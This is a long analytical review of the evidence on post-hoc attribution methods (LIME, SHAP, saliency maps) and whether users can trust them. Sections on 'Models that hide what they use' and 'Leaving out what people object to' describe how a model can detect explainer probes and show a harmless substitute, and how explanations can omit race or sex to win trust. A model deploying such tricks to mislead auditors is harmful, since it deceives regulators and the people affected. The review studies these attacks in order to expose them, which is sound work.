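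Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalise this difficulty. They ask how much an explanation narrows down the models a person has to consider. Suppose she knows the model belongs to some class and has seen its output for one case. She can rule out every model that would have given a different output and, once she sees the explanation, every model that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if it makes the class of remaining models less complex. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a class can fit random noise.

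By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function, and a SHAP explanation is uninformative if she knows only that it is a decision tree. In both cases, models consistent with the explanation can still behave in almost any way away from the input she is looking at. The same paper proves that SHAP becomes informative for trees of small depth, and that gradients become informative if the function has low slopes and curvature. A developer can also strengthen the explanation by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the input.

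Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations without such additions provide no tangible information about a complex model. Their definition does not support a conclusion this strong. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change even when it does not reduce the complexity of the whole class, and that effect may be what the user wants to know. Their conditions are still useful because a bank could meet them, for example by limiting the depth of its trees or by telling the officer that a list stays the same for all incomes within £3,000 of the applicant's.

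### Asking the model directly

The bank could also answer the applicant's question without an attribution. To find out whether £2,000 more would help, it only needs to change the entry to £32,000 and run the model once more.

Questions about a whole range need more runs and a limit on how sharply the output can change. Suppose the bank knows that its model's estimate never changes by more than 2 points per £1,000 of income. To find out whether a pay rise of up to £5,000 could move the applicant's estimate by 2 points or more, it runs the model at £31,000, £32,000 and so on up to £35,000. If the estimate moves by 2 points or more anywhere in the range, it must differ from 62 by at least 1 point at one of these five incomes, so the bank cannot miss the change.

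Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a model's steepness has a known limit, a test that queries the model at random points never reports an effect where there is none, and its chance of finding a real one approaches certainty as the number of queries grows. The impossibility result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds under this limit, because the models used in its proof can satisfy it.

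In general, the number of queries needed to detect an effect grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of 10 pixels and ask whether changing the pixels by up to 5 per cent could move the output by more than 1 per cent. They calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time. That estimate is too low if the effect appears only when all 10 pixels are near the end of their range, because far fewer random queries would land there.

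A loan officer can often query the model directly instead, because she usually cares about only one or two entries at a time. If she could type in a different income and see the new output, she could answer questions that her list of attributions leaves open. She would have to keep the altered file consistent, for instance by updating the debt-to-income ratio along with the income.

### Severe tests

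The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed any error in the claim. Scientists measure severity by calculating error rates, such as how often a drug trial of a given size would favour a useless drug and how often it would miss an effective one.

LIME and SHAP in their standard forms do not provide such rates. The bank can count how often its model was right about past applicants, but it usually has no similar count for the model's explanations. Suppose the officer's list puts income first. Unless somebody has measured how often the method does this when the estimate really depends mainly on debt, the ranking has not passed a severe test. The list may still be right, and a reliabilist could count the officer's belief about the model as justified if the method happens to be reliable,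 but she has little evidence that it is.

The choice of claim to test also matters. The officer believes that the estimate depended on income and would have been different with another income, so the relevant test compares the scores with the model's behaviour. Software that computes Shapley values exactly will pass any test of that computation, even if the officer's belief is false.

Errors are especially likely when a method fits a straight line to a sharply curved function. In the earlier model, risk rises by one point per £1,000 up to £35,000 and then falls steeply. A line fitted between £28,000 and £32,000 slopes upwards, but one fitted between £30,000 and £50,000 slopes downwards. LIME might therefore present a higher income as increasing or reducing the risk, depending on how widely it samples, and the officer cannot tell from a ranked list which range it used.

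Features that closely track one another cause a different problem. If income and debt-to-income ratio rise and fall together, a model can use either to make nearly the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that, in this situation, no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful to a single trained model and stable when the developer retrains it. It reports that SHAP's top feature changed on retraining in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, SHAP might rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio first in the rest.

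*The Attribution Impossibility* does not treat this as an error in SHAP, since each list may be correct for its own model. An officer who asks only what this model used can therefore ignore the result. It matters if she takes income's top ranking as confirmation that income is what counts. If the bank had retrained the model from a different random start, the debt ratio might have ranked first, with much the same recommendation.

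Some methods do attach an error rate to their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues followed LIME with Anchors, which searches for a rule such as "income below £35,000 and debt above £10,000". For cases near the applicant's that satisfy the rule, the model's output must stay the same with at least a chosen probability. The bank can test this by drawing new cases that satisfy the rule and counting how often the output changes. Günther and colleagues show that anchors, like SHAP, are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. A rule that passes the bank's test can therefore still leave most of the model's behaviour unknown.

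### Sampling uncertainty

LIME and KernelSHAP (the most popular way of approximating SHAP values) both rely on a random selection of variants, so running either again can change the scores even if the model and the applicant stay the same. This source of error is the easiest to measure.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, studied a model that predicted whether each of 6,172 criminal defendants would be rearrested within two years. For one defendant, LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 and 2,000 variants of the record. The team built versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that add a credible interval to each score, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability. With 100 variants, this defendant's intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 they were narrower and being female clearly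 ranked first. A user who saw only the scores from 100 variants could not have told from them that the ranking was unreliable.

The team computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 variants and checked them against scores computed from 10,000 variants. On the defendants' records, the LIME intervals contained the more precise score 95.5 per cent of the time and the SHAP intervals 87.9 per cent. For images of the handwritten digit 4, a user would need an estimated 200 to 20,000 variants, depending on the image and on how narrow an interval the user wanted. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many variants.

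A narrow interval shows only that the method's best linear fit has been estimated precisely. The models of income and savings have just four variants to test, so LIME can try them all and sampling error disappears. If it weights the variants equally, it gives income and savings 0.5 each, both for the model that requires the two and for the model that averages them. The line fits the averaging model perfectly but accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in the output of the model that requires both. Slack and colleagues also estimate this kind of mismatch, and the officer would learn something if her screen displayed it. But she still couldn't tell whether the model required both entries or accepted either, because a straight line fits those two models equally badly.

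Repeated runs can also agree on the wrong features. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the cases into six groups. Three features determined a case's group, and each group had its own set of three features that determined the answer within it. The team trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the groups instead of those that mattered locally. For one case, LIME largely recovered the local features when it sampled variants ten times closer to the input. Drawing more variants at the original distance would have made the runs more consistent without correcting the features they picked.

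Zhang and colleagues also applied LIME to a model that imitated a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Over 50 runs, it consistently selected the same features for two defendants, including age, race and the number of previous offences. They considered the explanations trustworthy because the results varied so little. But their experiment with the six groups shows that consistency is not enough, since LIME can select the same features each time because it keeps sampling from too wide an area. To check its officers' lists, a bank would have to repeat the runs, vary the sampling distance, and compare the results with how the model's output changes when the entries change.

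## Tests of attribution methods on models whose behaviour is known

Nobody knows in full what an ordinary model relied on, so when an attribution method ranks income first in a loan decision, the bank cannot check that ranking against the right answer. Researchers therefore build or alter a model so that they know what it relies on. They might write a rule that refuses every applicant from one postcode, or train a network on images to which they have added a mark that gives away the label. They then run an attribution method on the model and see whether it ranks the postcode or the mark highest.

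A failure in a test with planted features is easier to interpret than a success. The planted features are usually simple and prominent, so a method that misses them is unlikely to do better with subtle ones. But a method that finds a coloured square in the corner of an image may still miss a slight difference in contrast.

### Randomised models

A model whose weights are all random is known to have learned nothing, so it can be used to test attribution methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution shown as a picture, with a score for each pixel. The team took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph. If a map depends on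 what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

When the team randomised parts of the network, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using gradients at one of the network's last layers. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much the team randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost at once. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomising, so someone who looked only at which pixels stood out would have missed the change.

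In a second check, the team shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could learn the labels only by memorising them. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

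The team also ran an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A doctor who sees the outline of a tumour highlighted may therefore be looking at something that any network, or an edge detector, would have produced. She cannot tell from that map alone, because she has no map from a randomised network to compare it with.

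*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the check depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed this version. Guided Backprop can therefore reflect what a network has learned in some settings, but this doesn't help the doctor if her X-ray contains only one thing worth highlighting.

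### Agreement with people as a test of a method

Developers have often supported a method by showing that its explanations look right. Mattioli and colleagues observe that most experiments in the original paper on layer-wise relevance propagation, another method for neural networks, demonstrated the visual quality of its maps. An edge detector might also meet that standard, even though it does not use the model.

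Lundberg and Lee used a more careful version of the test in the paper that introduced SHAP. They told people how a small model worked, asked them to divide its output among the inputs, and compared their answers with the scores from SHAP, LIME and a third method. One model gave patients a sickness score:

| Symptoms | Sickness score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Fever only | 5 |
| Cough only | 5 |
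| Fever and cough | 2 |

For a patient with both symptoms, fever adds 5 to the model's output if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is $(5-3)/2=1$. Cough also gets 1. In another case, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned \$5, one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. Each of the first two men could have earned at least \$4 alone, so they share \$4 equally, and the first man gets the fifth dollar. The Shapley values are therefore 3, 2 and 0. SHAP came much closer than the other methods to the answers people most often gave.

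People who know a model's rule therefore seem to find how SHAP divides the credit natural. But users of SHAP do not know the rule and have to infer it from the scores. A doctor who saw scores of 1 for fever and 1 for cough would probably agree with both, since both are signs of illness. She would not guess that this model lowers a feverish patient's score from 5 to 2 when he starts to cough. The scores are correct Shapley values, but they make an absurd model look reasonable, so they do not help a doctor who wants to find out whether the model is sensible.

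Ranking attribution methods by how often people agree with them would reward methods that ignore the model. Suppose a program printed "income, debt, credit history" for every loan applicant without consulting the model. Loan officers would agree with it every time, even if the model based its decisions on applicants' reference numbers. They would agree less often with a faithful method, because it would list the reference numbers. To tell the two apart, someone has to run both on a model known to rely on an irrelevant feature and check which one lists that feature.

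### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) measured how far attribution methods agree. Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to the same model outputs, using data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, how to rank them, and whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. Data scientists interviewed for the study had met such disagreements in their own work and often had no principled way to resolve them.

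A disagreement can look more or less serious depending on the measure. Suppose LIME lists income, debt and credit history for an applicant, in that order, while SHAP lists debt, years in the job and income. The lists share two of their three features, but no feature has the same position in both.

Two methods can disagree without either being mistaken, because they may measure different things, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do for $\min(x_1,x_2)$. But the officer would read either list as a ranking of what the model relied on most, so if the two lists have different factors at the top, at least one would mislead her. Krishna and colleagues could not tell which, because they mostly did not know what their models relied on.

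An officer who learned that a second method ranked debt first would have reason to doubt that the model relied mainly on income. If she sees only one method's list, she never learns this. She also depends on whoever chose the method, who may have chosen it because its lists looked sensible.

### Models that hide what they use

A developer can go further and build a model whose explanations look innocent whatever it does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. The altered copies of a case that LIME and SHAP feed to a model are often unlike any real case. One copy might describe a 21-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The team trained a second classifier to tell altered copies from real cases, and used it as a switch between two models:

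$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model that the developer wants to use and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, but the explanation method mostly collects outputs from $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Two of the biased models used only race, and the loan model used only the applicant's sex. For loans, the harmless model used the size of the repayments relative to income. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify race or sex as important in any of the test cases. A loan officer who saw the explanations for the loan model might well have approved of them, because it is sensible for a lender to consider repayments relative to income.

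The trick hides the bias only in the explanations. The model still decides real applications by sex alone, so a table of approvals for men and women would reveal the bias. Researchers have also worked on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). But the officer sees neither the table nor the code, and she cannot tell from an explanation whether the system uses the trick.

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that has an incentive to deploy a biased model and must satisfy customers and regulators who inspect its explanations. An explanation from such a company deserves less weight than the same explanation from a neutral tester, because the company might offer a reassuring one whether or not its model was sound.

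We can estimate how much weight the explanation loses when suppliers doctor their lists. Suppose the officer thinks a new model is as likely to be faulty as sound, and that honest lists look sensible for 90 per cent of the outputs of sound models and 40 per cent of those of faulty ones. One sensible list then raises her probability that the model is sound from 50 to 69 per cent. If half of the suppliers with faulty models doctor their lists to look as good as a sound model's, sensible lists accompany 65 per cent of the outputs of faulty models, and the same list raises her probability only to 58 per cent. If all of these suppliers doctor their lists, her probability stays at 50 per cent.

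Attribution methods disagree, so a supplier can try several and install the one whose feature lists customers like best. This weakens the explanations as evidence, even if the supplier builds nothing deceptive. Mattioli and colleagues warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair. An explanation regains its value as evidence if someone with no stake in the sale chooses the method and tests it, ideally on versions of the model with known faults.

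### Faults that the user does not suspect

An attribution would be especially useful if it revealed a fault the user had not suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its films.

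The team used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, they put the tag "MGH" on all the training images of children just before puberty. They then added the tag to images that the trained network had placed in other groups. If the network moved more than 85 per cent of these to the pre-puberty group, they counted it as reliant on the tag. They counted a network as clean if none of the three signals switched 10 per cent or more of the images to any class.

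Four methods produced maps for both kinds of network. The team measured how alike two maps looked on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. By the rule of thumb they used, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on X-rays of hands:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
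|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods do well in the first row. If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can pick a tagged image, ask for an explanation of the pre-puberty output and see the tag highlighted. Researchers in several earlier studies also knew what to look for, which explains why they found attributions good at exposing spurious features, as in the well-known example of a wolf detector that relied on snow. The methods did much worse with the blurred background, even when the team knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the scores that correspond to the first row were between 0.13 and 0.21.

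As the second row shows, the maps highlighted the tag nearly as strongly when the network did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients even matched the ideal map better for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted might reject a sound network, so the highlighting is a weaker defeater than it appears.

The third row represents an engineer who suspects nothing and looks only at untagged images. She would get no warning if a reliant network's maps looked just like a clean network's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably expose an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb, only Guided Backprop's maps were very similar between the two networks. The other methods' maps differed considerably. This difference would help the engineer only if she had a clean network to compare hers with and knew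 how much the maps of two clean networks normally differ.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some people saw maps from SmoothGrad, some saw other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

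| Explanation | No warning, clean model | No warning, reliant model | Warning, clean model | Warning, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how sensitive an output is to an idea that the user names in advance, such as "stripes". Only people who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the reliant model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations do not work for users who lack prior knowledge. That conclusion fits the rejections, but the maps did help somewhat. Without any warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the reliant model one point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The SmoothGrad group's rating of 3 still indicated only hesitation,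 so the reliant model might well have gone into use.

The loan officer has one advantage over the engineer, because her list names its features. If the model relies on the reference number, "reference number" will appear on the list even if she hadn't thought of it. Her difficulty is more like the one with the blurred background. Suppose the model has learned that people in financial trouble leave more of the form blank. No single entry stands for the number of blanks, so the effect will be spread over several ordinary entries. The list will look familiar, and she won't find the effect unless she already suspects the blanks and asks someone to test them.

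### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attributions contain more information about unknown faults than these results suggest. In place of a human user, they trained a classifier to decide from a single explanation whether the network behind it was faulty. For each kind of planted signal, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of the faulty networks and 70 of the clean ones, then tested it on explanations from the rest.

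Given maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set of images and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. Guessing would have been right half the time. On the second set, the classifier did about as well with images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class the signal marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

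They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial explanations, they compared ideal maps with maps of pure noise. On the measure for known signals, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, whereas their own classifier was right 82 per cent of the time with ideal maps and 51 per cent with noise. This is a good reason to give little weight to the exact numbers in the first table above, but it does not affect the study with 200 people.

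The reply shows that attributions can carry information about a fault, but it does little to help a user who does not know what the fault is. The classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect. To train such a classifier, a bank would have to think of the fault and then build many copies of its model with it, so the person training the classifier would need the prior knowledge that the person reading the map would otherwise need.

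### Training a model to give agreeable explanations

If agreeable explanations are a sign of a good model, a developer might try to improve a model by training it to produce them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this idea in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using networks trained to name garments pictured on photographic backgrounds. The training images contained a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the right answer in 95 per cent of the training images. The networks learned to use it, and their accuracy fell when the researchers made the shortcut random.

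The team compared ways of steering a network back to the garment. Two of them acted on its attributions, by penalising scores outside the garment or rewarding maps that matched its outline. Another changed the training data, by adding copies of the images with everything but the garment removed. The team then measured three things:

- **Plausibility** was the share of the attribution that fell on the garment.
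- **Robustness** was accuracy once the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.
- **Fidelity** was how well the attribution's ranking of pixels matched their effect on the output.

To measure fidelity, they blanked out the pixels in steps, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest. If a ranking is right, the output should change early in the first run and late in the second. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after step $i$ of the first run and 0 if not, and let $L_i$ be the same for the second run. The score adds up the differences between the two runs over all $n$ steps, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

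$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Bigl(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Bigr)^{3}.$$

The weights are largest for the early steps. With 20 steps, the first counts eight times as much as the eleventh.

Training on the attributions raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average but robustness by at most 1.6. Training on the cut-out garments raised robustness by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller gain in plausibility. Neither kind of training reliably improved fidelity. When the background was the shortcut and matched the answer 95 per cent of the time, training on the cut-out garments made the network more robust, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

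When the shortcut was the coloured square and Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their forms of training, the network became more robust and relied more on the garment. Its attributions also moved onto the garment, but their fidelity fell. The team suggests that the training had changed the explanations more than it had changed the network. A user would have found the new explanations more convincing, although they described less accurately what the network was still using.

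One result from the same experiments favours attributions. For the convolutional networks that the team had not steered, fidelity was often high, especially for LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Explanations of a network that relied on the coloured square could score well by pointing at the square. These explanations differed from what people expect because they accurately reflected a flawed network. Anyone who chose explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

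Fidelity in this sense measures only how the output responds to one way of altering an image, and blanking out a patch may itself confuse a network. The images were also artificial. These doubts apply less to the finding about plausibility, because the team could check robustness by counting right answers.

### Tests on language models

Text makes it easy to compare attributions with human judgment, because experts can mark the words that matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, using 2,762 sentences from American news outlets, half of them biased. They trained four language models of the BERT and RoBERTa families, which are much smaller than the models behind current chatbots, to detect the bias. They then compared the words the experts had marked with those that scored highest on three attributions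 based on attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words.

The attributions agreed only modestly with the experts. Agreement was measured as the probability that a word the experts had marked would score higher than one they had not, so guessing would give 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, although the models classified the sentences well, scoring above 0.80 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Training the models to attend to the experts' words did not reliably increase agreement. For one attribution method, it raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.58 in the smaller RoBERTa model but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.48 in the smaller BERT model.

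The team also looked for circuits, small groups of components largely responsible for an output. They masked the biased words, restored the original activity of up to 30 components and measured how much of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned. The amount recovered had no consistent relation to agreement with the experts. The smaller RoBERTa model with ordinary training had the highest agreement, 0.69, but restoring its components recovered almost none of this ability.

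Chen and colleagues conclude that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties and that researchers should measure both. This is reasonable, but their experiment supports it only weakly. They compared only eight versions of the models and, more importantly, their second measure does not test the attributions. If restoring 30 components recovers little, the model may spread its computation over many more, and an attribution that identified the right words would still be faithful. A more direct test would plant a word that determines the answer and check whether the attribution method identifies it. Adebayo and colleagues report that Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021 and found that a method's performance depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

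Testing is harder with large language models. A common test removes the words that an explanation highlights and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this test does not suit such models. The same question can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also still call a review positive after a tester removes every opinion word, because it can answer from what it learned in training.

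Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss explanations that a model writes about its own answers, which are not feature attributions. But their first two points are also a problem for LIME and SHAP, which rely on removing words too. If an answer changes because of chance or a missing comma, these methods may attribute the change to whichever word was removed. Another obstacle is that LIME may need thousands of queries to explain one answer.

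The third point is less damaging to the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if the answer stays the same without the words an explanation highlights, one can take that as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Because of the problems with chance and wording, a tester needs to repeat the runs and compare the effects of removing highlighted and unhighlighted words. Suppose the answer changes in 12 of 20 runs after she removes a highlighted word. If it also changes in 10 of 20 runs after she removes an unhighlighted word, the highlighting is poor evidence of what the answer depended on.

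## Experiments on agreement and trust

The loan officer cannot plant features in her bank's model, so how much she trusts it depends on how she reacts to the list of features in the explanation. Researchers have studied such reactions by showing people explanations and asking whether they trust the model. The best-known of these experiments had an encouraging result.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

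Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They used only 20 training images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. Eight outputs were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent readers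 judged whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations worked because the students already knew that snow is not part of a wolf, and had learned in their courses that a classifier can rely on background features that will be missing from later images. LIME supplied neither piece of knowledge. Someone who had never heard of wolves or huskies could have looked at the same highlighted patches and concluded that white areas near the feet identify a wolf.

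It is less clear that the students' trust depended on the classifier's quality. They all saw the explanations second, so some may have changed their minds just because they had looked at the two mistakes again. They also saw only a bad classifier, and their trust would have fallen in the same way if explanations made people suspicious of every classifier.

Another experiment in the LIME paper avoids the second problem, because it compared the earlier classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity with a better version. The better version was trained on messages with many giveaway words, such as "Posting", removed. The earlier classifier scored higher on test messages from the original collection (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but lower on new web pages about the two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0).

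Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning, with 100 people for each version of the experiment. Each person compared the two classifiers' explanations for six documents and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Participants were good at picking the better classifier, even though it had the lower test accuracy.

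In this case people's trust did follow the classifiers' quality. Ordinary knowledge was again enough to expose the fault. When other participants marked words for removal from the worse classifier's training data, they removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of those were each chosen by at least half of the participants. The loan officer would be just as able to spot the fault if she were comparing two models and one of them relied on reference numbers.

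### Leaving out what people object to

If people reject a model because its explanation includes a feature they object to, someone can win their trust by omitting that feature from the explanation. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with law students and a model for bail decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether he had failed to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. Its predictions were correct for 83 per cent of defendants.

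The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so one group of students could see the model itself. Three other groups each saw a different explanation of it, also written as if-then rules. All three explanations gave the same output as the model for 97 to 99 per cent of defendants in a test set. The 41 students in this stage each said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the group saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
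|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

The explanations could match the model's outputs without using race or gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches every output can be misleading. In their example, two facts always occur together, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. A high rate of matching outputs therefore does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

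All four groups judged the same model, so the differences in trust cannot reflect its quality. Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1 per cent is probably one person, and one or two people could also account for the gap between 70 and 88 per cent. The gap between the groups that saw race and gender and those that did not is much too large to explain this way, and the students' written reasons mostly concerned those two features. Omitting the features students objected to affected their trust more than including the features they wanted.

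The students were wrong about the model, but they did not necessarily reason badly. The researchers had told them that state-of-the-art machine learning had produced the explanation, and an honest explanation is more likely to omit race if the model does not use it. They had no reason to suspect that somebody had removed it. They had a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but few people would infer from this that the model might be using race.

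Another six students could query the model through a program, for example to check how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense because students who can choose what to check no longer depend on what someone else decided to show them.

These explanations described a whole model in rules, whereas the loan officer sees scores for one applicant. However, Slack and colleagues built a switch that hides a model's use of race or sex from LIME and SHAP, and it would likewise give her a list with sensible features in place of the objectionable one. The law students' answers suggest that many officers would accept that list.

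### Varying faithfulness and agreement separately

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* reports an experiment with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors that separately varied how faithful an explanation was and whether it agreed with what experts know. The first of three tasks was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students could not. The second was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only to the students so that they would be the experts. The third was to tell monarchs from viceroys, another species of butterfly, and the researchers taught this to both groups.

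In each task, participants saw four pictures and were asked to imagine that each came from a different model with an accuracy of 97 per cent. Each picture had an explanation that highlighted either the part that matters or an irrelevant part. It also had a faithfulness score, explained to participants beforehand, that was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. The researchers invented the scores and drew the highlighting by hand so that they could pair either kind of highlighting with either level of score. Participants rated each model from −2 ("reject") to 2 ("recommend"). The researchers analysed only the ratings from experts who had identified all four pictures correctly themselves and laypeople who had got all four wrong.

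These are the average changes in the rating for the first two tasks:

| | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, butterflies (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of agreement when the score was high | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Effect of agreement when the score was low | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Effect of a high score when the explanation agreed | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
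| Effect of a high score when it did not agree | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

In the third task, where everyone was an expert, agreement raised the ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 points, and the faithfulness score made little difference.

The paper concludes that experts base their trust on agreement and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, since agreement had a statistically significant effect in every comparison, even after a correction for the 36 tests in the study. The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of their four comparisons was significant, the 0.80 in the last column. With the X-rays, the faithfulness score even seems to have moved the doctors more than the students when the explanation agreed (0.82 against 0.32), though the doctors' result did not survive the correction. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05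 divided by 36 is 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the larger figure.)

The second row of the table is the most worrying because a faithfulness score (F value) of 0.05 means that the explanation hardly ever matches the model's behaviour, even on similar pictures. The highlighted region therefore reveals almost nothing about what the model used. A doctor who accepted the score should have ignored the highlighting and relied on the 97 per cent accuracy. Yet the doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher when the highlighted region was the medically relevant one. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat maps was "more important than any F value stats". The doctors had no evidence against the score, though perhaps they distrusted it because it was unfamiliar.

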